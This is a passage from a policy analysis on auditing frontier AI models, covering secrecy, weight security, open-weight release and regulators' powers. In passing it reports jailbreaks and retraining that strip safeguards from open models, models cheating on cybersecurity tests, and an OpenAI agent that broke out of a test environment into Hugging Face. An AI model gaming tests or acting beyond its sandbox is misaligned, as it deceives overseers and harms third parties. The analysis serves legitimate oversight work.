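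The stronger reply, which Fathom, an organization that supports the bill, stresses, is that the government can revoke the license of a verifier whose work proves inadequate. Under the bill, an IVO can lose its license if a model it assessed proves inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient correction. An IVO therefore has a reason to report problems even when its client would rather it didn't. However, catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could keep its license for years before anything exposed it. The bill also shields IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except in cases of willful misconduct. ARI would let that protection shrink as the public came to rely on private examinations.

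ARI tries to weaken the financial tie between developers and verifiers. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers. Verifiers would rotate, and rules would limit the movement of staff between them and the developers. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and other economists published in 2013, supports this approach. They assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of the auditors' readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Pollution is much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, but auditors paid by the companies they check face similar pressure in both cases.

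A second difficulty is finding enough skilled people. King expects the bill to attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes. Many of those engineers may own shares in their former employers, so strict rules on conflicts of interest would shrink an already small pool. The government would compete for the same people. ARI thinks the government can maintain the necessary expertise but probably can't handle the volume of work. With six developers, five risk areas and two examinations of each, phase two would require 60 examinations per cycle, half of them by the government.

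More staff would not settle what standard auditors should apply. Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. On a simple calculation, the expected damage is $20 billion, so the model passes. An IVO that put the chance at 6 percent would calculate $60 billion in expected damage and fail the model. Current tests cannot reliably distinguish between these two probabilities, so a developer could choose the IVO with the more optimistic method.

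Fathom sees variety among verifiers as a strength, because they can compete to improve their methods while the law holds them all to one public standard. The Commerce Department would also have to approve each verifier's methods before licensing it, which should exclude the most lenient. ARI would instead have the government set the standards and judge whether developers meet them. That would make it harder for developers to seek out a lenient verifier, but an error in the government's standards would affect every developer at once.

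Compliance audits can start sooner because they check a developer against its own framework. But Stelling and colleagues found vague wording in most frameworks, which leaves an auditor little to check. The companies that promise the least will have the easiest audits to pass until a regulator sets minimum requirements for the frameworks, as both ARI and the FRONTIER Act propose.

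## When does disclosure harm security?

Anyone who checks a developer needs information that could do damage if the wrong people got it. Developers and officials give four reasons for keeping such information secret: it could help someone cause harm, it could help attackers defeat safeguards or steal a model, it is a trade secret, and it is a state secret. Since all four reasons can apply to different parts of the same test report, whoever decides what to publish has to go through it passage by passage.

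### Four reasons for secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest for information that would directly help someone cause harm. In the invented hospital case, the testers' transcripts would contain working instructions for breaking into a network. Publishing them would give attackers the model's help even if the company never released the model. But this risk justifies withholding only a small part of a typical report, and not a bare count such as 18 completed break-ins out of 40. The risk also lasts longer in some fields than in others. Instructions for exploiting a software flaw lose most of their value once users install the fix, while instructions for making a pathogen could stay dangerous for decades.

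Details that help attackers include the exact rules of a misuse filter, the activity that triggers an alert, and the layout of the network that holds the model's weights. A developer has good reason to keep these details secret while it still relies on them, but much less reason after it replaces them.

Trade secrets mostly concern training data, training methods and computing power. Publication can destroy a trade secret, because the law protects it only as long as the company keeps it secret. That is a good reason not to publish, but a weak reason to withhold the information from a regulator who must keep it confidential. Companies may also be tempted to call embarrassing results trade secrets. One way to check such a claim is to ask whether a competitor could use the information to build a better product, which is rarely true of a failed safety test.

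State secrets include the questions in a government's own tests and what its intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers. If a cybersecurity test relied on software flaws that only the government knew about, publishing the questions would reveal the flaws. The reason for secrecy is much weaker for procedural rules, such as who decides whether a model needs review, how long the review takes and how a company can object.

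### Do hidden flaws stay unrepaired?

Computer security has a long tradition of distrusting secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many security researchers similarly argue that attackers will eventually find a hidden software flaw, and that a company under no public pressure may never repair it. The usual compromise is to tell the company privately and publish later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days to repair them.

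Whether publication helps depends on how quickly someone can fix the flaw. Suppose attackers would discover a hole in a model's safeguards on their own after six months, and the developer would repair it after twelve. Without publication, attackers could use the hole for six months. Publication would reduce that to one month if it led the developer to repair the hole within a month, but would extend it to twelve if nobody could repair the hole for a year.

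When an AI system's safety filter misses a particular phrasing, the developer can often update it within days, but nobody knows how to make a model resist every jailbreak. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that AI researchers should not simply adopt the disclosure habits of computer security, because some kinds of misuse have no equivalent of a software patch.

The argument against secrecy is strongest when no outsider looks for flaws. David Rein of METR attacked Anthropic's monitoring and found vulnerabilities without giving would-be attackers the details. A developer that keeps its safeguards secret should at least be able to name an independent person who has tried to break them.

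Kouremetis found that more than a third of the passes on a set of cybersecurity tasks involved cheating. A classified test could have the same fault, and only people with a security clearance could discover it. Test designers have a good reason to withhold the questions, since a model trained on them would score too well, but they can still publish the types of task, the scoring rules and the checks for cheating.

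### The unpublished federal framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross that threshold. The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days.

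The order's 30-day period ends with a model's planned release to "other trusted partners", organizations that get early access and that the government helps to choose. News reports usually describe the period as ending with the model's public release. The order also states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing of new models.

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so outsiders expected to see the framework. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that it was complete. The official told Axios that material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft.

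White House staff briefed companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those attending. However, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when the framework was discussed.

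The public knows about the framework's contents only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on August 4, reports that the framework excludes open models and covers closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and employees have only limited access. In September, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) added that the framework has no process for publicly reporting incidents. Companies at the August briefing could not scan or photograph the text, so they were essentially relying on memory. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

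Officials have given few reasons for the secrecy, though they cited national security in a related case. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models, according to *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026). *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that the testing continues, with the results going to other parts of the government.

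There is a reasonable case for keeping the threshold secret, because it could reveal which attacks the government does not expect to be able to stop, and developers who knew the threshold could train models to score just below it. Neither argument justifies hiding the procedure for submitting a model or the conditions for becoming a trusted partner. A columnist at Semafor points out that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines or secret tests for car safety. He also suspects that the government does not yet have much of a method to hide. If he is right, publishing the framework would embarrass the government more than it would harm security.

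On September 9, 28 groups from the left and right, including the progressive Public Citizen and the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that the government may need to withhold some parts, but ask for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They warn that sharing these only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. In Nolan's report for Fortune, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that signed the letter, predicted a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work, "where it can be seen and questioned".

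The claim that secrecy favors large companies is plausible but hard to prove. Companies with less advanced models will probably not have to submit them, and some makers of open models may benefit from avoiding the review. But Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Early access also helps trusted partners, who can repair their systems or build products before their competitors can. As long as the list of partners and the criteria for choosing them are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government is choosing them for security or as a favor.

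The objection that companies cannot contest secret criteria is stronger. Suppose the NSA designates a small developer's model as covered because the model completed a set of simulated attacks. If the model cheated by looking up the solutions, the developer would have good grounds to object, but it could not discover the cheating without seeing the test or the logs. The developer could decline the review because the framework is voluntary, but it might hesitate after the government used export controls in June to force two Anthropic models offline. Like Thierer, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

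Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that brings legal cases against abuses of government power, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the records' value is "measured in weeks" because companies were already submitting models and Congress faced a September 30 deadline on related legal protections. By mid-September the government had released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found almost everything in them blacked out.

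On October 30, the government refused to release any part of another 30 records, totaling 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), they include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. As of early November, the government had released none of that document's text.

The government cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 of the act to withhold the seven pages. Exemption 1 covers classified information. Its use here is hard to reconcile with the official's August remark unless parts of the text were classified all along or officials classified them later. Exemption 3 covers information that must be kept secret under another statute. Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations and legal advice, but it generally does not protect a policy that an agency has adopted, and the government has already shown this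 framework to companies. The court may therefore have to decide whether the framework is still a draft, contains legally protected secrets or is a policy already in use.

### Disclosing less and still being checked

A redaction is easier to check when it comes with a reason. In lawsuits over public records, US courts usually require agencies to list each document they withhold and the exemption that applies to it, and a judge can read the document in private. The October list included the framework's title, length and date but not its text, and it gave Protect Democracy specific legal claims to challenge. The state laws on frontier models also require developers to justify their redactions.

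Delayed publication suits information that becomes less dangerous with time, such as the details of a flaw that a developer is repairing. A fixed date works better than a promise to publish "when safe", because otherwise the company or agency that wants secrecy would decide when it ends. But delay can also make information less useful. If the government published its framework in 2028, it would be too late to help companies that had submitted models in 2026.

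A developer can also file a full report confidentially with officials and publish only a summary, which keeps the details from attackers. But the developer can write a flattering summary. For example, "testers found some weaknesses, all of which we addressed" could describe one trivial flaw or a hole that took six months to close. An official or auditor who has read the full report should therefore confirm that the summary is fair.

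Secure rooms let auditors read sensitive documents without taking copies. The FRONTIER Act would allow developers to require this. The arrangement protects secrets well, but auditors have to work from notes and may be unable to run their own analysis. The White House briefing in August used similar precautions, but the readers were the companies under review. An independent reader could have checked whether the rules treated those companies and their smaller competitors fairly.

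### Proof without revealing the data

Cryptography offers a way to check some claims without seeing the secret at all. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. A developer might use one to show that a particular model, whose weights stay secret, produced a certain set of test results. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The developer combines the weights with a long random number and runs them through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. It publishes the fingerprint. Anyone who changed the weights would get a different fingerprint, and nobody can work out the weights from it.
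2. The auditor chooses 100 test tasks. Because the developer has already published the fingerprint, it cannot retrain the model to suit them.
3. The developer runs the model on the tasks, gives the auditor the answers and commits to every step of the calculation in the same way. Most steps multiply one large table of numbers, A, by another, B, to give a third, C.
4. The auditor picks a column of random numbers, r, and the developer must show that A × (B × r) equals C × r. If C is correct, the two sides always match. If any entry in C is wrong, they almost never do.
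5. The developer makes this check on encrypted or otherwise hidden values and sends a proof that both sides match and that A belongs to the published fingerprint. The auditor can verify the proof without seeing A.

If each table has 10,000 rows and columns, multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications, while the random check in step 4 takes about 300 million. These systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number p, like the hours on a clock. If the auditor draws r at random from p possible values, a false C passes with a probability of at most 1/p, which is less than one in two quintillion when p is about 2^61. Working systems use more elaborate versions of this check.

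The method works for small models but is still slow. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system zkLLM could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving 100 short answers that each needed one run would take about 25 hours on one machine. Frontier models are probably much larger, and an agent that works on a task for a day makes thousands of runs. Developers could use the method for short tests long before they could use it for agents.

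Even a perfect proof would verify only the calculation. A person would still have to judge whether the tasks were hard enough, whether the testers brought out the model's full ability, and whether the company had other models.

Special hardware slows the work far less than a zero-knowledge proof does. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner cannot normally read, and then sign a statement of which program ran. An auditor could put a secret test into the sealed area, the developer could add its secret weights, and only the score would come out. Companies already sell such chips, including Nvidia processors for AI. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine, and a developer that runs the audit in its own data center has physical access to it. In 2025 researchers showed with an attack called TEE.fail that someone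 with such access could extract secret keys from several of these systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

A developer can already calculate the fingerprint in step 1 for its weights, test logs or safety framework and file it with a regulator. If a dispute arises two years later, an inspector can recalculate the fingerprint from the stored file and see whether anyone has changed the file.

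### Protecting the weights

A model's weights are the most valuable secret a developer has, unless it publishes them. A thief who copies them avoids the cost of training and can remove the model's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the think tank RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting an unknown software flaw. It also defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop.

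| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional making an opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state hacking agency | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
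| SL5 | A top-priority operation by such an agency | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The right security level depends on who would want to steal the model. A model that can help someone break into a hospital would attract criminal groups, so it needs at least SL3. One that could give a country a military advantage would attract the attackers in the last two rows. RAND judged in 2024 that companies could not yet reach SL5, and that doing so would take years and require help from national security agencies. The strictest measures also slow research, because they isolate the weights from the networks and tools that staff normally use.

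Limiting how fast data can leave the servers is a comparatively cheap measure. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the connection allows only one megabyte a second, copying it takes about 11.6 days, which gives the company time to notice. Written answers to customers are much smaller, but a busy service needs many connections and has to stop a thief from using them all at once. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had introduced such limits.

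RAND assumes in its levels that an attack needs a certain number of skilled people. That assumption is weaker now that a small group with good AI agents may be able to attempt what used to require a large one. A developer's own agents can also pose an insider threat. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face began inside an isolated test environment, so a company has to protect its weights from the models it is testing as well as from people.

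Developers can disclose a good deal about their security without helping a thief. They can publish the security level they aim for, whether outside experts have tested their defenses, and when they expect to close any gaps. Network diagrams and lists of staff with access should go only to those experts.

### The regulator's own files

Giving secrets to a regulator creates another place from which they can be stolen. In 2016 hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and took unpublished company results, which traders used to make more than $4 million. In January 2024 an intruder got into an online tool where the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, kept security plans for chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken data but warned the plants that this was possible.

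An AI regulator's files could be an even more attractive target, because they would describe the weaknesses of several developers in one place. Sharing the files among agencies increases the risk of a breach. If each agency had a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one breach among five agencies with copies would be almost 10 percent. Proposals for states to share incident reports carry this risk, though states that don't share may miss a danger that appears in several of them.

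A regulator can reduce the risk by collecting less. Its staff can test a model on the developer's servers without taking a copy of the weights, and read the most sensitive records on the developer's premises. But the developer then keeps the evidence that might be used against it. Digital fingerprints of those records, filed with the regulator, would reveal any later changes. A legal duty to preserve the records, like the state laws' five-year rule for unredacted documents, would make destroying them an offense.

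## What changes when model weights are published?

Publishing a model's weights can increase transparency but reduce safety and make intervention harder. Researchers can test the model without asking permission, repeat the test years later and study the model's inner workings. But anyone can also remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring, and no authority can recall the copies.

### Open weights and open disclosure

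Published weights let outsiders see what a model does, but they reveal little about how its developer made it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture by a researcher who builds such models, distinguishes open weights from open source, which also requires the training data and code. Alibaba's Qwen has open weights, while OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, is fully open. Nvidia's Nemotron falls in between because Nvidia publishes much but not all of the training data.

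A developer that publishes weights may still neglect documentation. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, all prominent publishers of weights, scored between 26 and 32 on the 2025 transparency index, while Anthropic, which does not publish its weights, scored 46. Outsiders can make up for some of the missing documentation by running tests that the developer never ran.

Licenses can also limit what people may do with the weights. For example, Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, requires larger businesses that sell access to its Kimi K3 model to sign a separate agreement. Such terms are unlikely to stop criminals, but they do influence companies that fear a lawsuit.

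### The argument for restriction

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that the risks of publishing some highly capable models could outweigh the benefits, and that developers could pursue many of those benefits in other ways. The argument for restriction has four premises:

1. Some models can substantially help people who want to cause serious harm.
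2. Safeguards do not hold once other people have the weights.
3. Nobody can undo the release or monitor how people use the copies.
4. The added harm would outweigh the benefits of publication.

For cyberattacks, the first premise is now hard to deny. In August 2026 Zhipu, known as Z.ai outside China, announced the model GLM-5.3. It was so good at exploiting security flaws that the company held back the weights for two weeks of testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Researchers at Epoch AI later spent about $1,000 on computing to have GLM-5.3 attack the Firefox browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model worked backward from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The resulting attack could read the files of anyone who opened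 a malicious web page.

There is good evidence for the second premise too. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which sells a closed competitor, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, by government testers, similarly found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Someone who has the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing.

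The third premise follows from how downloads work. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer permanently loses control, including the chance to improve safeguards as people find holes in them. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise.

### Counting only the added harm

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what people could already cause with closed models and existing tools. An analyst would specify the threat, examine the existing risk and defenses, present evidence of the added risk, assess how hard it would be to defend against, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found the research of the time, including work on cyberattacks and bioweapons, insufficient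 to measure marginal risk.

In the invented hospital case, the effect of publishing the weights depends on what help attackers can already get elsewhere. In the earlier calculation, the model added one successful attack a year because its safeguards stopped 95 percent of the 200 people who tried to misuse it. If the company published the weights, all 200 could use the model's coaching, which raises their chance of success from 2 to 12 percent, so the model would add 20 successful attacks a year. If another free model had already raised their chance to 10 percent, publication would add four.

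Judging each release by its marginal risk has a weakness, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose five developers, one after another, publish models that each raise the chance of success by 2 percentage points. Each developer could truthfully say that its model added only four attacks a year, but together the models would have added 20. A regulator that used marginal risk would also need to track the total.

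OpenAI used a similar test before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. The retrained model was still less capable than the company's closed o3 model, and in biology it added at most a little to what other open models could do.

GLM-5.3 is a harder test for the marginal-risk view. In early fall 2026, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had restricted to trusted defenders in April. By his account, GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of new harm. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed in October. In *Was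 I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and unsure that "fine" was the right word.

A month without a disaster is weak evidence that a release was safe, since attackers need time to adopt a new tool. Individual attacks are also hard to interpret. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that whoever breached several South Korean banks around the start of October used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. If the reports are right, criminals do use such models, but the same attacker might have succeeded with other tools.

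### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, companies can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same ability without safeguards.

AISI compared GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, with older closed models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated networks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability as well as cybersecurity. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index and has a separate index for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses the cybersecurity index to place GLM-5.3.

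| Source | Date of estimate | Ability | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

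The estimates all measure the gap in months, but they show no clear trend and depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not.

Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building attacks. Mythos Preview was less than five months old when Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights. Barry's estimate instead implies that GLM-5.3 is at a level closed models had reached by early 2026, before Mythos.

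A model that is a few months behind can still be much less capable. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate set of 41 real browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models gained it on 20 flaws on average. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and an attacker who can run a model privately can keep trying.

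### Safeguards built to survive modification

Users can retrain a model to stop refusing requests, so some researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, even after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Removing the texts did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks.

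However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or a search tool found it. Filtering also works better for specialized facts than for general skills. Repairing software takes much the same knowledge as attacking it, so filtering would probably do little in the hospital case unless the developer accepted a model that was much worse at programming.

### The benefits of open weights

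AISI also describes benefits of open weights. Its own researchers need them for some safety work, such as studying a model's internal calculations. A hospital could use an open model to summarize patient records on its own computers instead of sending them to an AI company, and could keep using the same version for as long as it liked.

Open models are often cheaper as well. One run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. Low prices help attackers, but they also put pressure on the leading companies. Lawfare relays an Axios source's claim that those companies or their allies lobby the Trump administration every three to five months for a ban on open-weight models. A commercial motive is a reason to examine the evidence for the safety argument closely, though it does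 not make the argument wrong.

Users of an open model also do not need a supplier's permission to keep using it. According to *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself after OpenAI's agents broke into it in July, because closed models had failed to help. A government order can also cut off a closed model's customers overnight, as Washington's June directive did. Anyone with their own copy of an open model, whether a hospital or an attacker, could have kept using it.

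### The House chairs' report

On November 20, 2026, two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) announced the results of their investigation, which began in April and covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

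The chairs found that companies choose these Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open model matches them on price and performance. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had paid the developers, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely American businesses use the models.

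The chairs compare the trend to the spread of Huawei equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace. They acknowledge that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. But they warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Companies could still use the copies they already have under such a restriction, but they could lose access to later versions. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

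*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations. The chairs want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where models come from and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. They would bar those models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product, which would help a hospital find out which model its scheduling software uses.

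These proposals mainly address dependence on China. They would do less about the irreversibility of release, since an American open model equally good at hacking would be just as hard to withdraw.

### Intervention after release

Authorities can still act against the people and companies involved with an open model. They can ask or order a host such as Hugging Face to remove the weights, which would make them harder for casual users to find. But others may already have copied the weights, renamed them or built them into other products.

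Cloud providers have more influence over large models than over small ones. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. Many users therefore have to rent computing power, and a provider can verify their identity and close accounts linked to attacks. However, a well-funded group can buy a server with eight 80-gigabyte processors, which has room for the whole model.

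Prosecutors can charge people who use a model for crimes, but they must first identify them and may be unable to reach them abroad. Stronger defenses work even against unidentified attackers. If Mozilla delivered its fixes to users as soon as it published them, the attack that Ament and colleagues demonstrated would have no delay to exploit. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders can gain more from AI than attackers because they have more people and processors and can check software before releasing it. This is more plausible for a large software company than for a hospital with old, rarely updated equipment.

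### How the EU treats open models

The EU AI Act places fewer duties on the providers of most open models. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or information for companies that build on the model. They must still publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. To qualify, a provider has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a license that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licenses that limit commercial use or the number of users, so Kimi K3's terms would probably not qualify.

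The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whose providers must assess and reduce those risks whether or not they publish the weights. But efficient models can fall below the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations. A common estimate of training operations multiplies the number of weights used for each token by the number of training tokens and by six. For DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, that gives 37 billion × 14.8 trillion × 6, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission would have to designate such a model individually for these duties to apply.

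The Code of Practice uses a form of marginal-risk reasoning. Signatories do not have to apply its security commitment to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing the less capable model.

The EU's rules are weakest against people who modify a model after its release. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Retraining a frontier model to remove its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars, which buys far less computing power than that. The original provider can reduce this risk only before release, by testing how its model behaves after such retraining.

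## What powers do regulators have to stop a model?

While a model's weights are still on the developer's servers, a public authority could use any of eight powers, which the table lists roughly from mild to severe. The examples come from the invented hospital case.

| Power | Use in the hospital case | Who pays for a mistaken order |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Ask for the test logs | The developer, in staff time |
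| Test the model | Repeat the simulated break-ins with government experts | The developer, which must give access and protect its secrets |
| Order safeguards | Require a filter that blocks the coaching | Security staff whose legitimate requests the filter refuses |
| Delay release | Hold the model back until the filter works | The developer and waiting customers |
| Restrict use | Allow only vetted customers | Everyone left off the list |
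| Recall | End access for customers who already have it | Businesses that built the model into their work |
| Halt training | Stop work on a more capable successor | The developer and its future customers |
| Shut down | Stop every copy the developer runs, including internal ones | All users, and the developer's own research |

This ranking is approximate, because an hour-long shutdown may do less damage than a year-long delay. Halting training differs from the other severe powers in that it interrupts no existing service, but officials can use it only if they know what is happening inside the company.

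### Five choices that define a power

A law that lets officials stop a model has to name a trigger, the event or risk that allows them to act. If the trigger is actual harm, a regulator in the hospital case could not act until someone used the coaching against a real hospital. If the trigger is only that a model is "unsafe", the regulator could act at once, but the company could not tell in advance which test results would block the model's release.

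The law also has to set a standard of proof. In US law, "substantial evidence" means enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if another reasonable person would not. A "preponderance" of the evidence means the conclusion is more likely true than false. The model's 18 successes in 40 simulated break-ins might be substantial evidence that it endangers hospitals, but fall short of a preponderance.

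Lawmakers must decide who can order a model stopped. A cabinet secretary can act within hours but answers to the president. A judge is more independent but needs time to hear both sides and may know little about AI. Lawmakers can combine the two by letting an official issue the order and a court review it, but then they must choose whether the order stays in force during the review.

The maximum length of an order should depend on the strength of the evidence. Suppose that stopping a model costs its users and developer $100 million a day, and that the attack regulators fear would cause $10 billion of damage. A three-day halt would cost $300 million, so if it would prevent the attack, it is worth ordering when the chance of an attack exceeds 3 percent. If prevention takes 90 days, the halt would cost $9 billion, and the chance would have to exceed 90 percent. A short order on weak evidence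 can therefore be reasonable when a long one is not, especially if regulators use the time to gather more evidence.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has had all the milder powers and some of the severe ones since August 2. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. It can do this when the documents are not enough to determine whether a provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists.

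Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In European product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers products people already have. The Commission can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. A recall has no such condition and only has to be "necessary and appropriate". This is odd because a recall is more severe, although a court would probably expect strong evidence before finding one proportionate.

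These requests are orders in practice, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores one. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe €900 million. The Commission can fine a provider solely for refusing an information request, giving a misleading answer or denying access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

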